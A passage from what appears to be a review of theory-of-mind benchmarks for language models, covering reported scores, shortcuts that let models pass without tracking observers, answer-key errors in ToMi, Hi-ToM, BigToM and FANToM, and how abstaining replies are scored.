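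The human score of 87.5% comes from a small test in which eleven computer science students got 28 of 32 sets right. The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 95%. The students answered only the two-option question and the two lists, as Kim and colleagues considered the yes/no questions redundant for people. Models had to answer those questions too, which gave them more chances to fail.

### Newer models

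Jung and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures in eight models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the models correctly identified who had heard an utterance 93% of the time. But telling the models who had heard each utterance only slightly improved their answers to the questions about beliefs. Their main difficulty was therefore using this information.

Reasoning models brought the first large improvement. De Haan and colleagues reproduce joint scores from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, in which GPT-4o got 11%, DeepSeek R1 38% and o1-preview 44%. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never got above 2%, even at high effort. De Haan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because the joint score heavily penalises inconsistency.

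In 2026, Lukas Frei reran part of the benchmark on four frontier models. GPT-5.5 had the highest joint score, 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. As before, the models did much better on the two-option belief questions than on the lists, where they still scored clearly below humans.

The comparison with 2023 is approximate. Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to preserve the mix of conversation lengths, belief types and information that the absent speaker did or did not learn. Frei also graded the answers with a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, whereas the original scoring matched set phrases and measured vector distances. A phrase matcher can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so some of the improvement may come from the new grader. The grader is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because o1-preview had already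 reached 44%. GPT-4's 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning is also a fairer starting point than 12.3%, because newer models usually reason before they answer.

Other results from 2026, which are for individual questions, look higher. Lei and colleagues tested models on 324 belief questions with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 88% right, Gemini 3 Flash 83%, Qwen3.5 81% and Gemma 4 69%. All except GPT-5.4 did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

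Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, tested models on questions from 18 of FANToM's conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 90% and the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 72%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data that included the remaining conversations, and its score rose from 78% to 95%. As with Flan-T5-XL, such a score doesn't show that the model is consistent.

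Some researchers have nevertheless compared per-question scores with the human joint score. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, call 87.5% the human average per question and compare it with the 80% that GPT-4o achieved with their event-tracking program. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) includes an "accuracy level" of 87.5% on FANToM among its requirements for human-level theory of mind, without specifying which score it means. GPT-5.4 would meet this requirement on the per-question results above, but GPT-5.5 would not meet it on its joint score.

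### Crediting people with too much or too little

Frei describes two opposite kinds of error. In the first, the model assumes that a latecomer knows what the group discussed earlier. In one example, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and describes a different experience. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Josue's story as something Nathaniel knew, because Josue had told it to the group.

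Lei and colleagues found the same error even with their own perspective-building method. Models sometimes treated a person who had heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it. They also tended to treat a person who had heard a later remark as knowing an earlier one on a related subject.

In the second kind of error, the model doesn't count people as knowing what they plainly heard. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are talking about support networks when Tatianna joins them and explains how she uses her own experience of hardship to help others. Jada replies that this turns a challenge into an opportunity. Cash is present throughout, but GPT-5.5 required an explicit statement that Cash's beliefs had changed. According to Frei, this caution often makes models leave people off the lists.

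Both errors already occurred in 2023, when models more often listed people who did not know something than left out people who did. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the first error but, in most models, increased the second. The reasoning models that did worse on ToMi's true-belief stories had a similar problem.

GPT-5.5's caution is partly reasonable, because Cash certainly heard Tatianna's claim but may not have accepted it. FANToM doesn't allow for this because, as Wagner and colleagues point out, it assumes that everything people report is true. Frei also found a doubtful answer key for an item in which Collin seems to mistake Nina for someone else, and suggests that graders may need to examine the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer.

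## How can a model pass without tracking the observer?

A model can answer correctly about an observer by relying on the order in which the story names places, on a verb in the question, or on the story's resemblance to a well-known plot. The clearest demonstration is the short program Le and colleagues used to solve all of the 2018 data without representing any character.

### A program without characters

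The program picks a rule from a keyword in the question, and the rules for belief questions look for the word "exited" in the story:

- **"Beginning" (memory):** give the first location of the object.
- **"Really" (reality):** give the last location of the object.
- **"Look" (first-order belief):** give the object's last location before the last "exited".
- **"Think" (second-order belief):** give the object's last location before the first "exited".

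If nobody exits after the sentence that first places the object, both belief rules give the last location.

In the false-belief version of the kitchen story, only Ana exits. The milk is in the fridge just before she leaves, so the program correctly answers "fridge" to both belief questions. In the second-order story, Ana exits, Ben moves the milk to the pantry, and then Ben exits. Just before the last exit, the milk is in the pantry, where Ana will look because she has come back and seen it. Just before the first exit, it is in the fridge, where Ben expects her to look. In the true-belief story nobody exits, and both answers are "pantry". The program therefore gets all twelve combinations of story and question right.

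The program succeeds only because the 2018 stories follow three fixed templates. If someone asked where Ben will look in the false-belief story, it would still answer "fridge", even though Ben put the milk in the pantry himself.

Le and colleagues designed ToMi to defeat such rules. In their pseudo-code, the generator puts two people in a room with an object, then shuffles the order in which one of them moves it and the other leaves. The one who left may come back or go elsewhere, and the mover may leave too. A third person sometimes enters and leaves, and sentences such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen" add irrelevant names and places. The old data had a separate template for each type of story, so a model could identify a true-belief story by the absence of "exited". ToMi uses the same generator for all types and discards surplus stories until the types are equally common.

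On ToMi, the program gets 77.5% of the questions right, about the same as the trained memory network (77.2%), but the program answers all six questions correctly for only 36.5% of the stories. It probably gets all the memory and reality questions right, since the object moves only once. If so, it gets about 66% of the belief questions right.

Some regularities remain in ToMi. Every story begins with two people entering a room and a sentence that gives the object's location. The object then moves exactly once, from one container to another, so every answer is one of two places. Nobody tells anyone else about the move. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a longer set of rules could solve ToMi, but point out that the rules would have to take the characters into account. A program with such rules would track observers in a narrow sense, by recording who was in the room when the object moved.

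### When a simpler question has the same answer

Suppose a third person, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben in the kitchen, and a test asks, "Where does Ben think Ana thinks Cleo thinks the milk is?" This is a third-order question because it names three layers of belief. But if all three people watched everything together, the correct answer is the milk's actual location.

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, propose a measure of how many layers a story really separates. They split the question into successively longer parts: what Ben believes, what Ben thinks Ana believes, and what Ben thinks Ana thinks Cleo believes. For each part, they find the latest event that settles it. If s₁, …, sₖ are the events that settle the k parts, the effective order is the number of distinct events among them:

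r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|

The effective order can be anything from 1 to k, and a question has full effective order if r = k.

Suppose all three people see the milk in the fridge. Ben moves it to the pantry and later to the table. Everyone notices who leaves, and nobody comes back.

| Who leaves | Ben's belief | Ben on Ana's belief | Ben on Ana on Cleo's belief | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | table (second move) | table (second move) | table (second move) | 1 |
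| Ana and Cleo together, between the moves | table (second move) | pantry (first move) | pantry (first move) | 2 |
| Cleo before the first move, Ana between the moves | table (second move) | pantry (first move) | fridge (start) | 3 |

In the second row, a model can ignore Cleo completely and still answer "pantry". Only the third row requires all three layers.

Some coincidences are still possible at full effective order. If Ben's second move in the third row had put the milk back in the fridge, r would still be 3, but the correct answer would also be the milk's true location. You et al. therefore check separately whether the answer matches the true location or the answer to a shorter part of the question.

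They applied both checks to the hardest level of existing benchmarks, using records from the programs that generated the stories to reconstruct who perceived what. One of these benchmarks was Hi-ToM (2023), which has questions up to the fourth order and characters who sometimes make false claims.

| Benchmark | Layers named | Questions audited | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
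| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have full effective order. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer is also the object's true location or the answer to a shorter part of the question. The same is true of 67% of second-order questions, so adding layers made these coincidences more common.

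Layers collapse for three reasons. In Hi-ToM, 54% of collapsed layers come from people sharing the same decisive event, such as Ana and Cleo leaving together. Another 33% come from idle gaps, in which one person stays longer than another but nobody touches the object in the meantime. The remaining 13% come from remarks that settle several layers at once, such as when someone announces what another person believes.

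A low effective order shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model used it. The audit of ExploreToM covers only the location questions in a released sample, and most of the second-order questions in that sample are not about locations.

The audit makes some training results less impressive. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning on questions up to the third order raised a half-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions from 24% to 86%. Most of those questions need at most two decisive events, so the gain is weaker evidence of generalisation to deeper reasoning than it appears. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that long training of this kind could reverse the usual rise in difficulty with order, and took this as a sign that the model had learned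 quirks of the data.

### HopToM

To avoid these shortcuts in their test, HopToM, You et al. decided who would perceive each event and which questions to ask before writing the stories. HopToM has 100 scenarios, each written as both a narrative and a dialogue. Every version has five questions with full effective order, one for each order from first to fifth, and four control questions. Most of the control questions need fewer decisive events than the number of layers they name.

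They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended thinking, and 20 people on a small part of the set. The scores on questions with full effective order, in percentages, were:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

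The human scores are a poor baseline for the models. Participants could not reread the stories while answering, so the test also measured their memory, whereas the models had the text throughout. Each human figure comes from only 60 answers about three stories, and people did as well on third-order questions as on first-order ones.

The models' scores also depend heavily on whether they reason first. With extended thinking, their mean score on the narratives was 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. The 20% score is for answers given without extended thinking, so it is not the limit of what these models can do.

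Results from two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, give more direct evidence of shortcuts. You et al. divided the questions above the first order by whether the correct answer matched a simpler one, such as the object's true location or the belief of the last person named. Gemma got 64% right and Qwen 56% when the answers matched, but both got only 10% right when they didn't. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter part of the question.

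In HopToM, higher-order questions depend on earlier events in the story, so the answer to a fifth-order question tends to be one of the earliest locations. A model that simply names an early location may be right, and You and colleagues suggest this as a reason GPT-6 Sol and Claude did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth.

### Cues in the story and the question

Even when a scene is well designed, the story's wording can reveal the answer to a first-order question. Many stories state that the character did not see the change. For example, Kosinski's story about the cat adds that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". A model that has learned to respond to such sentences with the object's old location can answer correctly without working out what John saw. FANToM's conversations have no narrator to supply such a sentence.

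The verb in the test sentence also matters. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that 41 open-weight models gave to two endings of a story. The final sentence used "thinks" in half the stories (as in "John thinks the book is in the…") and "looks for" in the other half (as in "John looks for the book in the…"). On average, "thinks" pushed the models towards the old location, whether or not John had seen the book move. People had the same bias, probably because speakers often say "John thinks" when they doubt that John is right.

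The bias helps a model on false-belief stories and hurts it on true-belief ones, so a test that uses only "thinks" and only false-belief stories will overestimate the model. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John was present when the book moved. John's presence affected people's answers more than any model's, while the verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model. The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

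Trott and colleagues also mentioned both locations twice in each story and varied which location comes first and which comes last. Otherwise, a model could score well by copying the most recently mentioned location. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) likewise uses stories designed to prevent models from succeeding through recency, copying or familiar templates.

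Word overlap is a related cue. If the correct option repeats a phrase from the story and the wrong one doesn't, a model can choose correctly by matching words, without tracking the observer. This strategy fails in FANToM because the wrong belief options have more word overlap than the correct ones.

### Answer options

When a question comes with answer options, a model may find the right one by elimination. You et al. asked the same 900 questions from HopToM's narratives with and without seven options. Adding the options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 44%. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36% to 30%. Claude's multiple-choice score alone would suggest that it had almost solved the benchmark. The options may have helped it eliminate wrong answers or made clearer what kind of answer was expected.

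Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found the opposite effect in reasoning models. Removing the fifteen answer options that Hi-ToM normally offers raised DeepSeek R1's score from 55% to 69% and that of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode from 48% to 63%. With reasoning switched off, removing the options lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56% to 51%. They concluded that the reasoning models had been looking for ways to justify an option instead of following the story.

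Removing the options could also have raised the score if it shortened the reasoning. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for models that allowed it, which is very roughly 8,000 characters of English. Most of DeepSeek R1's errors on Hi-ToM were in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer.

One tested remedy is to withhold the answer options until the model has finished reasoning, then let it match its conclusion to one of them. This improved scores on Hi-ToM, where the answer is a location named in the story. It didn't help on two benchmarks with more open-ended questions, such as why one child smiles at another, because the model often reached a plausible conclusion that wasn't one of the options.

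Without multiple-choice options, a test still marks only the final answer. *OmniToM* (2026) asks models to label the individual beliefs behind an answer, and gives an example in which the final answer is correct but one of those beliefs is wrong.

### Familiar plots

The Sally-Anne test appears in many textbooks and articles, so a language model may simply have learned that the person who comes back looks where they left the object. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, which had done well on Kosinski's original stories.

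Ullman made four small changes to each of two stories so that the person in question should no longer have a false belief. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and in the other, Mark moves John's cat.

| Change | Wrong answer | GPT-3.5's probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
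| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 97% |
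| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the old place | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the answers instead of learning to multiply. The same reasoning applies to a model that correctly identifies what Sam believes only when the story follows the usual plot.

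In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a larger test of 183 questions, which included the original false-belief stories and Ullman-style variations. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around it. On stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original items right but none of those with transparent containers or with "on" instead of "in". An older model, davinci-002, got 67% and 71% on these two variations. A model guessing between two locations would have got about half of them right, so GPT-4 must have been systematically giving the answer that fits the usual plot.

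Shapira and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged this. People seldom write about someone looking for an object and finding it in the obvious place, so a model trained on human text may tend to predict a surprise. Training to be helpful may add to the problem if it leads the model to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

A model might also fail because it misses an ordinary inference about the scene. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step to find the source of the errors. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Such a model may be able to reason about beliefs but not realise that the character has seen the contents.

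These results are now mostly out of date. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues tested newer models on the same kinds of alterations, but wrote new stories because the models might have seen Ullman's in training. In one, a box of toys has a label for Nike shoes, and in another, Lin moves a flower while Adu is at school. The scores combine the answer with the reasoning behind it. The four reasoning models scored between 85% and 100% on the five alterations other than transparent containers and "on" for moved objects. Claude scored 100% with thinking and 70% without.

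The other two alterations put the flower in a transparent container or on a suitcase. GPT-5 got half marks for the container, and every other score was zero. In its reasoning about the suitcase, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and stressed that Adu didn't know what had happened while he was away, but overlooked that he could see the flower as soon as he came in.

De Haan and colleagues think that these two stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene, and that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new ability. Claude's explanation is also consistent with it relying on a familiar plot. The wording may also have made both stories harder. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified the character's belief in the story about the toys, which includes a statement that you can see what is inside the box. The story about the flower in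 a transparent bag has no such statement. The suitcase story leaves out Ullman's sentence about looking around the room, and both flower stories keep the sentence about not knowing what happened. With only one story for each alteration and no human scores, the study can't separate these explanations.

New alterations written by hand are useful as tests only for a limited time, because models can learn from any set that becomes public. Ullman raised this concern in 2023 and apologised in a footnote for probably making later researchers' work harder.

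### Generating new stories by program

ExploreToM, a 2024 system by Sclar and colleagues, is based on the idea that a program can produce new stories faster than people can and search for the ones that a particular model gets wrong.

Each story is a sequence of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone a fact. The researchers programmed how each action changes both the scene and everyone's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the room, the program records that both know it is salted and that each knows the other knows. A modifier can add a secret witness or make someone miss the event while distracted by a phone. The program reads the answers to its questions from these records, so no language model has to write them. A person who checked 100 of the answers agreed with 99.

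To find difficult stories, ExploreToM uses A*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial solutions first. It ranks a partial story s by

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the share of questions about s that the target model answers correctly, and h(s) is a penalty that grows when few random continuations meet the researchers' requirements, for example on the number of people. The search adds up to three actions at a time and favours low values of f, so it moves towards stories on which the model fails. A language model can then rewrite the bare list of actions as a more natural story. Sclar and colleagues used only the bare versions for testing, because agreement with the answer key fell to 89% after rewriting.

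Most stories generated without a deliberate search would be useless for testing beliefs about beliefs, or even simple false beliefs. When Sclar and colleagues randomly generated stories using ToMi's actions, at least 78% had no question whose answer depended on which person the question was about.

In the hardest groups of stories, GPT-4o answered only 9% of the first-order questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered none correctly. These are the worst cases from a search designed to find failures. On a random sample of belief questions from all the stories built against each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Stories built against one model were also difficult for the others, so the weaknesses the search found were not all specific to one model.

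A hard story doesn't necessarily test whether a model tracks observers. Both models did worse on questions that every character would answer the same way. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters' answers would differ. Much of the difficulty therefore came from following the events. This fits the audit by You and colleagues, in which ExploreToM's second-order questions about locations had a mean effective order of only 1.07.

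Training on ExploreToM raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but its score on FANToM stayed below 1%. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to the length of its conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training examples had at most 300. But ToMi and Hi-ToM also resemble the training stories much more closely than FANToM does, so the gains could partly reflect practice with the format.

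To test more strictly whether a benchmark requires reasoning about beliefs, Yi and colleagues propose giving the model a verified record of how the scene changes and keeping only the tasks it still fails.

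## When is a wrong answer the fault of the scene or the answer key?

A model can track an observer correctly and still get no credit, because the story leaves out a fact on which the answer depends or because the answer key is wrong. Such false failures matter more as models improve. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that a share ε of the keys is wrong, and that a model chooses the truly correct answer with probability a. Of the answers that count as errors, the share caused by bad keys is

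εa / (εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a))

The more accurate a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they cause about 7% of the apparent errors of a model that is right 60% of the time, but 72% of those of a model that is right 98% of the time. *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of how well models recognise idioms, reports this effect. Human annotators judged a large proportion of the bigger models' "wrong" answers to be valid. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on ToMi as 90%, so a small number of wrong keys could account for much of the remaining 10%.

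### What a character can see

Suppose Ana comes back to the kitchen after Ben has moved the milk. Where she will look depends on the pantry door.

| Scene when Ana comes back | Observer answer for Ana |
|---|---|
| The pantry is closed | fridge |
| The pantry is open and the milk is in view | pantry |
| The story doesn't mention the door, and all containers are transparent, as in the 2018 stories | pantry |
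| The story doesn't mention the door, and all containers are opaque, as in ToMi | fridge |

The last two rows have the same text and opposite keys. Nematzadeh and colleagues don't state in their stories that the containers are transparent. The networks they trained could learn this from 10,000 examples, but a language model that reads a single story has to guess it. If the model answers "fridge", it has tracked Ana's knowledge correctly by ToMi's rule, under which she knows the new location only if she was in the room during the move.

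Jung and colleagues note that ToMi also assumes characters observe everything that happens in their room. Ana would count as perceiving what Ben does even if she were at the sink with her back to him. The assumption is less plausible for larger places. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, point out that someone in the USA does not witness everything that happens there.

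The obvious remedy is to state the rule for who perceives what. When Jung and colleagues asked models to list the characters who perceive what each sentence describes, they told the models to assume that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere. With a general rule like this, the model still has to work out who was where.

More specific help can give the answer away. Pi and colleagues added phrases to a story about a woman who finds a transparent container of ice cream with a misleading label. Without them, GPT-4 gave the right answer about her belief 20% of the time. Adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. Its score rose to 40% when the story mentioned that she looks at the container, and to 90% when she also "recognizes what is inside". But that last phrase practically states her belief, so the question then tests little more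 than reading.

Gandhi and colleagues report that GPT-4 stopped failing on transparent containers once the prompt included a line saying that the character could see through the object. This is hard to reconcile with the result for "anyone can see inside", unless naming the character matters or the prompts differed in some other way.

Naming the perceivers of every sentence is even more explicit, but models given this information still made many errors. When Jung and colleagues supplied correct lists of perceivers for ToMi stories, the average score of eight models rose from 71% to 83% on true beliefs, but only from 50% to 52% on false ones. Some of the true-belief errors therefore probably came from uncertainty about who had seen what. The lists can also change which answer a model favours. Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 81% on true beliefs but fell from 80% to 32% on false ones.

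### ToMi's unclear rooms and wrong keys

In one ToMi template, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in the basket. After Ethan goes to the kitchen, Oliver moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks it is still in the basket. Sclar and colleagues showed this template to 20 crowdworkers, and 80% of the answers matched the key when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry.

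ToMi never specified where the pantry was. Pantries tend to be in kitchens, and Ethan is now in the kitchen, so people assumed that he would know about the apple. Readers must infer even the basket's location. Oliver is in the front yard when he moves the object out of the basket, so the basket must be there too.

Sclar and colleagues corrected the set by adding a sentence such as "The basket is in the front yard" wherever a story places or moves an object. They also fixed wrong answer keys that earlier researchers had reported for some second-order questions. The added sentences do little to weaken the test, because they describe the rooms and the model must still infer what the characters know.

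You and colleagues later recomputed the answers to 1,998 second-order questions in a balanced release of ToMi. Their program agreed with the answer key on all 550 questions classed as "ToM", which involve a false belief, but on 68% of the 1,448 classed as "no-ToM". A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the key or the program is wrong, since both depend on assumptions about what characters see. If the key were wrong in every mismatch, a perfect model would score only 77% on the full set of 1,998 questions.

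Such errors would lower a perfect model's score on true beliefs and leave its score on false beliefs at 100%. o1 and o3-mini showed a similar pattern on a reworded version of ToMi, but errors in the answer key can't fully explain it. At high effort, o3-mini got 28.5% of the true-belief questions right, far below 68%. GPT-4o also did worse on true beliefs (64%) than on false beliefs (90%) when Jung and colleagues tested it on the corrected stories.

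You et al. found a plainer fault in Hi-ToM, where 138 questions appear in two copies with different answer keys. They include 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions but no reality or first-order questions. A model that answers both copies the same way must get at least one wrong, so it can't score above 77% on the fourth-order questions across both copies.

### Errors in the list of perceivers

A program that records who perceived each event can compute the answers about what each observer knows, but those answers are only as reliable as its record of who perceived what. Jung and colleagues built Percept-ToMi with a program by Sclar and colleagues that represents people, rooms and objects as a connected graph. The program treats everyone connected to a changed part of the graph as a witness to the change. Jung and colleagues checked 50 samples by hand, found two kinds of error, and corrected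 both throughout the data.

- **Too many perceivers.** For "Olivia loves the skirt", the program listed Olivia and two people in the same room. Olivia hadn't told anyone, so only she should count.
- **No perceivers.** For "The slacks is in the pantry", the program listed nobody, although Ella and Benjamin were there. The next sentence places the pantry in the master bedroom, so the graph probably had no link yet between the pantry and the people.

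The first error doesn't affect where anyone will look, but it would penalise a model that correctly listed only Olivia. The second could change an observer answer, because under the rule used for Ana's kitchen, Ella's sub-list would contain no location for the slacks and her answer would become "does not know". The sentence about the master bedroom is also the kind the correction had added, so fixing one ambiguity helped create an error.

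When Jung and colleagues labelled FANToM's conversations by hand, they counted newcomers as present from their first words, even if those words were about how interesting the conversation was, because nobody could tell when the newcomer had started listening. Two of the researchers agreed on all 20 samples they compared. This shows that they applied the rule consistently, but a newcomer who praises the conversation has presumably heard some of it before speaking.

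### Stories and keys written by a model

GPT-4 generated BigToM's stories, and some don't match their answer keys. In one, Azola is expecting a package containing a book. The wind blows it off her doorstep, and a neighbour replaces it with a package containing a scarf. Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book". The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or a scarf, and a model gets credit only for answering "a scarf". The key makes sense if "the package" means the one on the doorstep, but the last package mentioned is the one with the book.

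To check the BigToM data, two members of Gandhi and colleagues' team rated 100 templates and agreed 94% of the time on whether the stories followed the assigned structure. But a story can follow the structure and still have a doubtful answer. Chung and colleagues later excluded 50 of 1,250 BigToM questions because the stories omitted an event that the answer key required.

Kim and colleagues had three workers read each FANToM conversation for coherence, but only one person seems to have checked each belief answer. They removed about 8.6% of the question sets, but at least one doubtful item remained.

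In that item, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves. Nina later joins and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

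What Nina heard is not in doubt, but the question is about what Collin thinks she heard, which depends on who he thinks she is. The mix-up may well be a mistake by InstructGPT, which wrote the conversation, but a model being tested has only the text to go by.

A reader of Frei's post argued that the benchmark and the language model relied on different assumptions about the participants. The benchmark treated access to information as decisive, while the model treated the mistaken identity as decisive. Frei agreed that these were competing explanations and not an obvious failure to track what each participant knew. The reader suspected that many other failures were similar, and suggested finding out what a system assumes about the participants before judging whether it applies those assumptions consistently.

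This is a good defence of the answer about Collin, but it would excuse too many wrong answers if applied everywhere. For example, nothing in Josue's conversation supports Claude Opus 4.8's assumption that Nathaniel knew the story about Ecuador. A grader who accepted any consistent account of what the participants know would also have to accept one in which everybody knows everything.

### Replies that commit to nothing

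Models sometimes reply that the story doesn't contain enough information. GPT-5.5 in effect did this when it required explicit proof that Cash's beliefs had changed. Such a reply may be wrong, but it is a different mistake from giving the omniscient answer.

Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) wrote 30 versions of the Sally-Anne test and 30 stories about containers with misleading labels for *ToMChallenges*, and sorted models' errors into three types. In a true failure, the model credits a character with knowledge the character shouldn't have. In an over-conservative reply, the model refuses to infer the character's belief. In a hallucination, the model adds or contradicts facts, for example by inventing a note in a backpack. The counts below cover two answer formats, with 720 answers per model, and omit a few miscellaneous replies.

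| Model | True failure | Over-conservative | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 194 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 117 | 52 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 45 | 11 |

Almost all of davinci-003's errors were true failures, but about half of the two newer models' errors came from caution. On the stories with misleading labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 37% of the direct questions correctly, but none of its errors were true failures. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model usually confused the characters' knowledge with its own.

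The wording of those stories may have caused some of the wrong answers. In one, Neila opens a bag labelled "plate", finds a vest and closes the bag. Juanita then comes in and sees the bag. The question begins "After Juanita opened the bag" and asks what she would expect to find in it. The answer key gives "a plate", but Juanita can see the vest once she has opened the bag. Ma and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many would have given the expected answer.

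Sclar and colleagues found even more misleading scores for GPT-3.5, which got 1% and 0% on two sets of altered ToMi stories, mostly because it replied that the text contained no information about where one character thinks another will search.

In one of their prompts, Gandhi and colleagues forbade such replies, telling chat models always to pick an option and never to answer that there was not enough information. This simplifies scoring, but it forces models to guess on items that really are unclear, such as the one about Mei's oyster. It also can't work when the observer doesn't know the answer. ExploreToM's location questions, as listed by Sclar and colleagues, expect the name of a room or container, so no reply is correct for an observer who has no idea where the object is.

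"Ana does not know where the milk is" is a claim about Ana, and "the story does not specify where Ana thinks it is" is a claim about the text. Only the first can be an observer answer. A scorer can keep them apart as follows:

| Reply to "Where does Ana think the milk is?" | Ana has a false belief (fridge) | Ana is ignorant | Ana has a true belief (pantry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fridge" | correct | invented belief | outdated belief |
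| "The pantry" | omniscient answer | omniscient answer | correct |
| "She does not know" | missed belief | correct | missed belief |
| "The story does not specify" | abstention | abstention | abstention |

Abstentions earn no credit here, but reporting them separately keeps them from inflating the count of omniscient answers. In the ignorance column, a reply such as "there is no information" could mean that Ana doesn't know or that the model is abstaining. A follow-up question about whether Ana knows would settle which.

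The ignorance column is also hard to interpret without the other two. In FANToM, the correct answer to a belief question is often that the person doesn't know, so a model could do well on those questions by always giving that answer. It would then fail on questions about people who did hear the information. A reality question also shows whether the model itself found the fact it claims the observer lacks.

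### Checking the key

Computing the key from a record of events prevents many human errors, but ToMi's keys also came from a program. A second, independently written program exposed the mismatches. On ExploreToM's location questions, the program by You and colleagues agreed with the released answers 98.5% of the time. That agreement is much better evidence that the key is correct than the fact that software produced it.

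People still have to judge whether the text supports the intended answer, and strict screening can discard most of the candidate stories. Human screening for SimpleToM, a set of short stories, kept only 1,147 of 3,600.

*TWIST* (2026), a benchmark for conversational memory, has a fuller procedure that would suit stories about observers. Two people label every item without seeing the answer key, someone adjudicates their disagreements, and items that fail this step are dropped. Published scores must cite the version number of the key, and there is a public process for correcting errors. Before the human check, three language models labelled the 200 candidate items, which helped to find suspect ones, including eight on which most of the models disagreed with the key.

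*TWIST* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

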